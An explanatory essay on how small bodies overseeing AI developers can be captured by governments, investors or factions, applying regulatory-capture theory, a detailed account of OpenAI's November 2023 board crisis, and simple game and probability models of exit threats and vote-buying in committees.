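# How small bodies that oversee powerful AI are captured by governments, companies and internal factions

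## Which bodies oversee powerful AI, and what counts as capturing one

An oversight body is a small group with formal authority to stop, change or supervise what an AI developer does. Company boards, trusts, safety committees and government agencies can fill this role. Capture is the lasting diversion of such a body from its founding purpose toward the interests of a party that can put pressure on it. That party, the captor, may be a government, an investor, the company under supervision, or a faction, meaning a group inside an organisation (such as its founders or staff) that acts together to control decisions. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying American regulators of railways, trucking and airlines. It also applies to AI, but needs some adjustment because the overseers of AI are few and recent, and the companies they oversee created several of them.

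### The bodies and their legal setting

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of OpenAI, the for-profit company behind ChatGPT, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the company's board. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute are government teams that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Both began by working under agreements with developers and had no power to license models. Another kind of body, so far only proposed, is a small council of trustees who would steer an AI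 system far more capable than today's on behalf of everyone else.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains why this duty only loosely constrains them. Outsiders harmed by a decision cannot sue under it. Shareholders can, but courts apply the business judgment rule and do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, which leaves the directors about as much freedom as those of an ordinary company.

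McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that a benefit corporation can use its public purpose as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that its legal form will do little to stop it. They see more promise in a controlling nonprofit or trust because it changes who picks the directors, while benefit-corporation status changes only what the directors must consider.

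### What capture means

Most writing on capture starts from *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly to the industry's benefit. Many economists at the time saw regulation instead as a way for well-meaning officials to fix failing markets. Stigler treated the state's power to compel as a product that industries get in exchange for votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. The benefit they most want is usually protection from new competitors.

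Later scholars made Stigler's article on economic regulation almost synonymous with "regulatory capture", though the phrase appears nowhere in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Dal Bó's 2006 survey, *Regulatory Capture*, distinguishes a broad sense of the term, in which special interests influence state action of any kind, from a narrow one, in which regulated firms manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The narrow sense fits AI better, provided that "agency" includes private boards and trusts and that the captor can be someone other than the regulated firm.

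Capture in either sense can occur without bribery. Zingales (2014), in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, notes that capture is pervasive because ordinary economic incentives drive it, and that it would be easier to fight if it involved only illegal behaviour. Dal Bó's survey covers several channels other than bribery, including lobbying through information, coercive pressure and the revolving door (the movement of people between an overseer and the organisations it oversees).

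### Why concentrated interests outweigh diffuse ones

Stigler's reasoning about who wins implies that a person should find it worthwhile to fight over a policy only if *p* × *s* is greater than *c*. Here *s* is what the person has at stake, *p* is the chance that their effort changes the outcome, and *c* is the cost of learning about the policy and fighting over it. Stigler estimated that American oil import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of roughly 205 million Americans, and one person's chance of changing the policy was close to nil, so almost no effort was worthwhile. For an oil refiner, both *s* and *p* were far larger.

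Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, retells the argument in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022). Consumers are "rationally ignorant", a term he takes from Anthony Downs, because they have too little at stake to make it worth finding out what the stakes are. Producers know exactly what to ask for, and there are few of them, which eases a problem Mancur Olson described in the 1960s, that each member of a group would rather let the others pay for the lobbying.

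Peltzman saw this happen in 1970–71, when he served on a White House committee that wanted more competition in rail and truck freight. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the shippers and railroads that stood to gain from it did not actively lobby for it. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that most of the 435 representatives had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan failed. But in 1975 Ford, by then president, asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months, and within five years Congress had enacted every item on the committee's old agenda. An organised minority can thus lose its advantage, as the truckers did when inflation and the cost of bailing out bankrupt railroads made the status quo too expensive to defend.

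Halting an AI release likewise imposes an immediate cost on one company, its investors and the employees who hold its shares, while the benefit, a somewhat lower chance of serious harm, is spread over everyone. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls staff and suppliers with large stakes in an AI company's future profits "superstakeholders", and argues that they threaten the company's mission more than ordinary shareholders do.

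Writers disagree about who would capture a government regulator of AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler and Olson directly and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose income AI threatens have at least as much reason to press a regulator. Both are forecasts. By Stigler's logic, any group with a large stake and the ability to organise has an advantage, not only AI developers.

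Stigler was writing about millions of voters, none of whom had much reason to study freight rates. A trustee or committee member overseeing AI, by contrast, has one vote in five or ten and strong reason to study the issues they vote on. They have less excuse for ignorance, but a captor also has far fewer people to win over.

### A test for capture

People allege capture much more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out what a sound allegation must contain:

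1. A statement of the public interest at stake, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
2. Evidence that decisions shifted away from that interest and toward the interest of the alleged captor.
3. Evidence that the captor intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They add that the diversion must be consistent or repeated. They use "industry" in their definition only as shorthand, and accept that a labour union or an activist group could be the captor.

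The public interest is hard to define in any field. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the definition from statutes. The nearest equivalent for a private body is its charter, and AI charters are loosely worded. Anthropic's stated purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", which supporters and opponents of almost any release could both cite. A narrower mandate, such as halting models that fail a named test, gives critics a clear standard for judging decisions.

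Showing who gained from a decision is not enough to establish a shift. Stigler found that American states in the 1930s allowed heavier trucks where railway hauls were longer. He attributed this to the railways' influence, since trucks competed with them mainly over short distances. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on Carpenter, suggest instead that states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and that heavy trucks are less dangerous on emptier roads.

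Most allegations of capture fail to prove intent. Writers on capture have long quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would favour the railways more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter proves only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted capture. Stigler wrote that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss call the board probably the closest American case, but they still find proof of the industry's intent and action elusive.

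Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high standard will miss some real cases. This matters more for AI companies than for public agencies. Outsiders see so little of what the companies do that a lack of proof is weak evidence that no capture occurred. Stokel-Walker quotes the tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill on how hard it is to judge the governance of companies that don't have to disclose much.

The third condition also separates capture from things that resemble it. A body that drifts, makes mistakes or reaches a decision that suits the company has not been captured unless the company worked to bring that about. Advocacy is not wrong in itself, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* grants affected groups a legitimate right to argue for their interests. The test is whether the pressure moved the decision away from the body's purpose, not whether it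 was legal, because a captor can divert a body by lawful means such as declining to reappoint a member.

Capture can also be weak or strong. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still gains something from the regulation, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or replace it. They use "corrosive capture" for influence that loosens rules and enforcement, in contrast to Stigler's cases, where industries wanted rules that kept rivals out. An AI developer that wants to release a model sooner has an obvious interest in corrosive capture. A strongly captured body can do harm merely by existing, as Olney's letter implies, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry that unusual company structures could falsely reassure governments, which would then supervise AI less than they should.

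### The four parts of an overseer's power

Formal power is what a body's rules allow it to do, and effective power is what it can carry out and keep in place. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

Effective power has four parts, and an opponent can attack each one separately.

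Whoever appoints, reappoints and removes an oversight body's members can shape its decisions before anyone votes. Co-option means filling the body with people who owe their seats to those it oversees. The usual defence is insulation, meaning rules that protect members from dismissal, financial pressure or instruction.

A committee can halt a dangerous release only if it learns of the danger. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release it. The outside committee may overrule that decision, but the people who made it have more direct access to the evidence.

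Overseers need money for staff and independent tests, and their own finances can bias their judgement. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

**Making a decision stick.** A body's decision can be undone by the people who must carry it out or by those who can walk away. OpenAI's old board was vulnerable to this, even though its seats were well protected because the directors chose their own successors and no investor could vote them out.

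### A council of five votes on a release

Suppose a council of five must halt any model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and a halt takes three votes. A company's new model has passed nine safety tests and failed one. Two members want to halt it, two want to release it, and the fifth, Chen, leans toward halting. Her vote is pivotal, meaning that changing it would change the outcome, so the company only has to win her over.

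The company could try to replace Chen if her term is about to end and it nominates her successor. It could send the council the nine passing test results and leave out the failure, in which case Chen would vote for release in good faith. If the company also funds the council, it could have cut the budget for outside testing months earlier, so that nobody found the fault. And if Chen does vote to halt, the company's senior engineers could threaten to resign unless the council reverses its decision. A longer term of office would help protect Chen from being replaced, but it wouldn't help her learn about the failed test.

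Suppose the council votes 3–2 for release, with Chen in the majority. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, whether this counts as capture depends on what happened before the vote.

| What happened before the vote | Did the decision depart from the council's purpose? | Did the company mean and cause the departure? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed all ten results and convinced Chen that the tenth test was faulty, as it was | No | No | Lawful influence |
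| Chen studied the failure and judged, on a close call, that the help was not "serious" | Open to dispute | No | Honest disagreement |
| Chen never opened the test report | Yes | No | Incompetence |
| The chief executive told Chen that her reappointment depended on her vote, and she gave way | Yes | Yes | Improper pressure, and capture if it lasts |

A single vote under threat is not yet capture, because the diversion has not become lasting. It becomes lasting if Chen and her colleagues approve the next four releases against their own reading of the tests because they remember what the chief executive said. He then need not repeat the threat. The published tally is 3–2 in every row, so an outsider would need the full test report, the chief executive's messages and Chen's own account of why she voted that way to tell which row describes what happened.

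## The threat to leave: how OpenAI's board was defeated in November 2023

No investor could remove the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, yet they reinstated him five days later. They gave in because nearly every employee had signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors stepped down.

Much of what the public knows about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission. The case made public sworn depositions, private messages and emails, and went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, notes that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

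### Four votes out of six

The board had six members that month. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent, meaning they had no job at the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on strategy at a policy research centre.

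Three other directors had resigned not long before, which shrank the board from nine members to six and cut the majority needed to remove Altman from five votes to four. Sutskever and the three independent directors had exactly four, so Altman could have kept his job by winning back any one of them. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

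This explains much of the secrecy. At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a memo on Altman's conduct, illustrated with screenshots, and sent it to them as a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had known of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The memo was 52 pages long, according to the deposition. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), an investigation for The New Yorker, describes a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others compiled. The dossier may include other material, such as a second memo that Sutskever wrote about Brockman.

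On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also wrote that Altman had created an environment poorly suited to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.

Sutskever had little first-hand knowledge of this. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She also told him that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this claim from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. The memo named several people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever knew of no director who had spoken to them. Asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He also said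 he had believhe knew the facts about an allegation concerning a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, but later realised that he did not.

The independent directors had grievances of their own. Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than any single act, led to the firing (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, reporting from the trial for The Verge). In video testimony covered by the local news site Piedmont Exedra, McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. She said the directors doubted that they could trust what the chief executive told them, partly because of events they had learned about only from outsiders. The memo therefore added to suspicions the board already had, which makes its weak sourcing less damaging but doesn't make the individual allegations true.

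Sutskever testified that he still held a financial stake in OpenAI, that it had risen in value since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. These interests give him a reason to be gentle with the company, so his criticism of Altman carries somewhat more weight than his criticism of the old board.

### From the firing to the letter

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) dates the decision to Thursday 16 November, when the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night and Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday, and immediately published their announcement online. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, got 10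 to 15 minutes' warning in a call from Murati.

The directors said they fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example. On Sunday they added that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

Other people supplied the missing explanation. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues in an email on Sunday morning that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss". Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reprinted the email from the court record. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

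Murati could have given the staff a different account, since so much of the evidence came from her. Toner testified that Murati did not want to tell her team that her own conversations with the directors had weighed heavily in their decision. In testimony that Field quotes, Toner said Murati was watching which way the wind blew and failed to see that "she was the wind". Murati remembers it differently. In testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, she stood by her complaints about Altman but said she had wanted him to stay, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and had feared that the company was about to fall apart.

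Meanwhile, Microsoft prepared to take in OpenAI's staff. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who came with him. Microsoft estimated that taking in the whole OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, a figure Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. It covered the employees' pay and the OpenAI shares they stood to lose.

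Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI staff, would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's leaders, joined a call with the board. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but that the talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This account is one person's memory of a brief conversation, given nearly two years later.

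By Sunday Murati, the board's own appointee, had moved to rehire Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. In texts that night, Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to join them.

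Early on Monday 20 November, Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" The staff letter reached the board that day. About 745 of some 770 employees (97%) signed it, though Field gives the number as more than 750. They threatened to resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors stepped down. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman three days earlier, also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

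Employees had a financial reason to want the crisis over. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. Money was not the only reason to sign, since many employees admired Altman and had heard almost nothing from the board. But those who expected to sell shares within weeks had a conflict of interest in judging whether the chief executive should go.

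Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. In exchange, the old directors got an investigation into the events behind the firing and an agreement that neither Altman nor Brockman would have a board seat at first. At trial, Sutskever said he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra.

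### Choosing the new directors by text message

Discussion of who would sit on the next board took up much of Tuesday. Altman, who then held no position at OpenAI, discussed it in a text thread with Nadella, Scott and Smith. The court first released the thread with the candidates' names blacked out. A largely unredacted version came out when Nadella testified in May 2026, and GeekWire published the names.

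Scott rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive and investor, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, where he had been on the board for 14 years. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, formerly of Xerox. Smith offered two people with links to Netflix. Scott added a list of six names and joked that he could quit his job for six months and do it himself.

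By the evening Altman had settled on a board of three: D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Smith objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky a choice, since he would have a say over Altman's future. Altman said he could accept it and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

On the stand, Nadella admitted that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his own suggestions. Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem and that the board needed maturity. He called the old directors' handling of the firing "amateur city".

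GeekWire reports that the Microsoft executives suggested eleven people for the board, not counting Scott's joke about himself. None of the eleven joined the three-person board that took over that night, and only Desmond-Hellmann got a seat later, in March 2024. Summers joined over Smith's objection. By that count, Microsoft had little success getting its choices onto the board.

Counting the people who joined the board, however, won't reveal a veto, which keeps people out. Neither Greene nor Gordon became a director, and the reason Nadella gave, loyalty to a competitor, matters to Microsoft's business but has little to do with a charity's mission. The thread shows that the man the board had just fired was asking his largest investor to approve the people who would supervise him, though it doesn't establish that either candidate would otherwise have got a seat.

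### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the promised investigation and oversaw its work. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board the same month.

That finding leaves open whether the firing was reasonable or foolish, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it has stopped trusting even if nothing he did obliges it to. Readers would need the evidence to judge, and OpenAI published none of it.

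According to Ronan Farrow, one of the two New Yorker reporters, no written report exists. He said in an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and that the public saw only a press release of about 800 words, which described a breakdown in trust. He contrasted this with the firm's work on the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, where the published reports ran to hundreds of pages. Farrow and Marantz found that many employees and executives had expected a written report. Altman told the two reporters that the directors who joined afterwards had received oral briefings, but a person involved in the matter disputed that.

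Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence and was too far removed to judge the inquiry. Nobody has shown that the investigators reached the wrong conclusion. But the departing directors had given up their seats partly in return for this review, and without a written record, neither they nor later directors can check its findings.

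### The exit game

The reason the directors gave in becomes clearer if their choice on Monday is set out as a simple game. They could hold firm or reinstate Altman. Suppose that, by their own lights, the outcomes had these values:

- 10 if Altman goes and the staff stay
- 4 if they reinstate Altman
- 0 if Altman goes and the staff leave, so that the board governs an empty company

The numbers are invented, and only their order and spacing matter. Let *p* be the directors' estimate of the chance that the staff would stay. Holding firm is then worth 10*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*, and giving in is worth 4. The board should hold firm only if *p* is greater than 0.4.

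On Friday the board must have thought *p* was well above that. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". A board that put *p* at 0.8 would have valued holding firm at 8, twice as much as backing down.

The letter was evidence against that estimate, though not proof, because people can sign a threat they don't mean to carry out. Suppose a letter with 97% of the staff behind it had a 90% chance of appearing if they truly meant to go, and a 10% chance if they would stay after all. By Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability once the evidence is in, *p* falls from 0.8 to

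(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

Holding firm is now worth 3.1, and giving in is still worth 4. The letter could make giving in the better choice without convincing the directors that everyone would leave. For a board that began at 0.8, it only had to be a little more than six times as likely to come from staff who meant it as from staff who were bluffing.

Microsoft's offer made it unlikely that the staff were bluffing. An employee who resigns in protest normally gives up a salary and any unvested shares, and may find that nobody else has followed. If Microsoft covered those losses, employees would lose little by leaving. Its $25 billion estimate averages about $32 million per employee. The staff did not know that figure, but they knew that one of the world's richest companies had offered them jobs alongside Altman. Each signature also gave the remaining staff more reason to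 sign. Someone who had seen 700 colleagues sign could expect others to move to Microsoft too, and shares in a deserted OpenAI to be worth very little.

The same reasoning gives a general threshold. If *S* is the value of removing the CEO and keeping the staff, *R* the value of reinstating him and *E* the value of an empty company, the board should hold firm when *p* is greater than (*R* − *E*) ÷ (*S* − *E*).

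| The board's view of the outcomes | *S* | *R* | *E* | Holds firm if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty company is the worst result | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Concessions make reinstatement easier to accept | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| An empty company is bad but has some merit | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| An empty company is better than reinstatement | 10 | 4 | 5 | No minimum: it always holds firm |

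A threat to leave has no force against the last kind of board. Even if everyone is certain to leave, the board's payoff is 5 for holding firm and 4 for giving in. This preference isn't absurd for a charity whose purpose is safe AI, because a board that thinks a company is dangerous might rather close it than hand it back.

At least one director seems to have come close to that position. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but said that at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'". Murati thought the whole board shared Toner's view. When Altman asked her whether it was time to send the letter, she replied that it wouldn't matter,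 because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

She was wrong, and no published testimony fully explains why. Part of the reason may be that the directors valued the outcomes differently and decided by vote, with three of the remaining four needed for a majority. Sutskever had changed sides, and D'Angelo was already trying to negotiate a new arrangement, so only one more vote was needed, from either Toner or McCauley.

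Microsoft's offer may also have changed the consequences of a staff exit. In the simple game, the staff scatter and leave the company empty, but in November 2023 they would have kept building the same technology together, under Altman, inside a commercial company that no charity controlled. A director who preferred no OpenAI at all to one run by Altman could still prefer Altman's OpenAI, with D'Angelo on the board and an investigation pending, to Altman's laboratory at Microsoft. If so, the offer weakened the board in two ways, by making departures more likely and by making them worse in the eyes of the directors whom a plain resignation threat would not have moved.

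### Was it capture?

The trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI did not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman or who forced them to take him back, because the verdict depended on when Musk sued. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case. The time limits were three years for the claim that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. The jurors did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal.

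Capture, as defined earlier, occurs when a person or group intentionally diverts a body from its purpose and the diversion lasts. Three accounts of the crisis fit that definition to different degrees.

The best evidence that Altman and his investors overpowered the overseers is what they wrote at the time. Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to broker. Microsoft set up a new company to employ the staff in about a day, and its executives then vetted candidates for the board. In December 2023, Toner said OpenAI had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman (Fortune, 2023). Farrow and Marantz write that Altman told Murati his team was looking for damaging information about her and the people who had removed him. Altman says he doesn't remember saying this.

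On this account, the pressure was deliberate and it worked. The directors reversed their decision because of what would happen to the company if they didn't, not because they had learned anything new about Altman's honesty.

However, Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not order anyone to sign the letter. Its contract gave it rights over major changes to OpenAI, but no vote on who ran the company. Nadella testified that he did not want to hire the team, and that he feared losing its members to competitors. His offer would also have had little effect if the staff had been content to see Altman go.

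The staff and Microsoft may instead have corrected an inept board, and considerable evidence supports this reading. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. The directors acted on a memo drawn largely from one executive and did not interview the witnesses it named. They gave their main investor minutes of notice and named two interim chief executives in three days. The near-unanimity of the staff is also some evidence, because they knew the company best. If the staff were right, the pressure moved the board back toward its purpose and would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, however strong it was.

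But the staff knew less about the case against Altman than about the company. The memo was secret, Murati had not told her team about her part in it, and the public explanation was only a phrase. The signatories objected mainly to the process and could not judge allegations they had not seen. A clumsy dismissal also does not show that its grounds were false. Murati, who led the effort to bring Altman back, stood by her criticisms of him under oath, although she described them as "completely management related" and not about safety.

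Her testimony suggests another possibility, that the board had good reason to act but had not prepared. Murati had objected in writing to Altman's management as early as September 2022, long before she passed screenshots to Sutskever for his memo. All three independent directors concluded that they could not rely on Altman, and McCauley's point about trust is hard to dispute. A part-time board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot supervise the company, whether or not any single lie was serious enough to justify firing him.

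In the exit game, preparation would have meant raising *p* before Friday. The directors could have secured Murati's public commitment before appointing her, written down reasons they could publish, and had someone ready to speak to the staff and Microsoft within the hour. Each step would have meant telling more people about the plan, when losing one vote would have ended it. Sutskever's fear of a leak was therefore reasonable, and so was the staff's anger at being told nothing. The directors needed secrecy to win the vote, but it left them with almost no allies when they announced the decision.

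This last account fits the testimony best, and it is compatible with much of the first. The directors had serious but poorly checked grounds, and people with large stakes in the company then used the board's isolation to defeat it. It is still unclear how much of the memo was accurate. WilmerHale's investigators were in a position to determine that, but OpenAI has not let anyone else see what they found about it.

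Even on that account, the five days alone were not capture, because Toner and McCauley left the board after losing and did not stay to serve Altman's interests. The board would be captured only if it later repeatedly set aside its purpose because of who had chosen its members or what had happened to their predecessors. The candidate thread is evidence that Altman and Microsoft tried to influence the choice of members, but their documented success was limited.

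The letter may also deter later directors. Every OpenAI director who has joined since knows that 97% of the staff once threatened to leave and that the board gave way in about a day. A director who considers overruling Altman today would therefore start with a much lower *p* than the 0.8 in the example, and might drop the idea before the staff made another threat.

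## Buying and threatening votes in small committees

The staff letter of November 2023 put every OpenAI director under the same pressure at once. A captor can also approach members one at a time, with an offer or a threat for each. In a simple probability model, a larger committee is harder to capture this way because more people have to give in, but a determined captor can violate the model's assumptions.

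### How many members a captor needs

Suppose each member of a council has a 0.2 chance of being compromised, meaning that they will vote to release a dangerous model whatever the evidence. Suppose also that these chances are independent, that all the honest members would vote to halt, and that a halt takes a majority. In a council of five the captor needs three members, and the chance of having at least three is

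10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

A single overseer would be compromised 20% of the time. In a council of nine, the captor must compromise five members, and the chance of capture falls to 2.0%.

If there is also a 5% chance of a shock that compromises all the members together, such as a government order or a threat by the whole staff to resign, the risk for five members becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.058, or about 10.5%. For nine members it becomes 6.9%. Going from five members to nine then removes only about one-third of the risk, compared with about two-thirds without the shock, and no number of extra members can bring the risk below 5%.

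| Council and rule | Compromised members needed to force a release | Independent risks only | With a 5% common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 1 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Nine members, five votes to halt | 5 | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Five members, three votes to halt | 3 | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Five members, four votes to halt | 2 | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| Five members, two votes to halt | 4 | 0.7% | 5.6% |

A council's voting rule matters more than its size. A founder who worries about rash decisions might require four votes out of five to halt a release, but a captor could then block any halt by controlling two members, which is easier than capturing a single overseer. Letting any two members halt a release cuts the risk that a captor can block a halt to 0.7%, but a rival company that wanted to stop a harmless model would need only two members, and would have a 26% chance of controlling them.

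All these figures understate the risk of capture, because they assume that the honest members agree. If the evidence is mixed and the members would honestly vote 3–2 for a halt, the captor needs only one of the three in favour. If each has a 0.2 chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Enlarging the council also makes capture more likely once members are more likely to yield than to resist. If each has a 0.6 chance of being compromised, a captor has a 68% chance of controlling a five-member council and a 73% chance of controlling a nine-member one.

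The 0.2 is invented, and anyone really trying to capture a committee would choose whom to approach and what to offer them rather than leave it to chance.

### Pivotal bribes

An outsider can sometimes buy a committee's decision for almost nothing, even when any one member deciding alone would have demanded full compensation. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) proves this with a scheme that pays members differently if their votes decide the outcome.

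Dal Bó's 2004 version of the paper explains it with three neighbours who own a piece of green land. A developer wants to buy the land cheaply and build on it, and the sale needs two of their three votes. Suppose each neighbour would lose $10,000 if the sale went through. The developer offers each of them one cent for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote is pivotal. Each neighbour then faces the following payoffs.

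| How the other two vote | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | No sale: $0 | No sale: 1 cent |
| One yes, one no | No sale: $0 | Sale: −$10,000 + $10,000 + 1 cent = 1 cent |
| Both yes | Sale: −$10,000 | Sale: −$10,000 + 1 cent |

In every row, she gains a cent by voting yes, so she votes yes whatever she expects the others to do. Her neighbours reason the same way, and the sale passes 3–0. Nobody's vote is pivotal, because any one of them could have switched without changing the result. The developer therefore keeps every promise by paying three cents in total, while the three neighbours together lose $30,000. Promising each other beforehand to vote no would not save them, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

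A sole owner would have held out for $10,000, so adding members made this decision cheaper to buy. Each neighbour's vote decides the outcome only when the other two are split, and the developer has promised a large payment only in that case.

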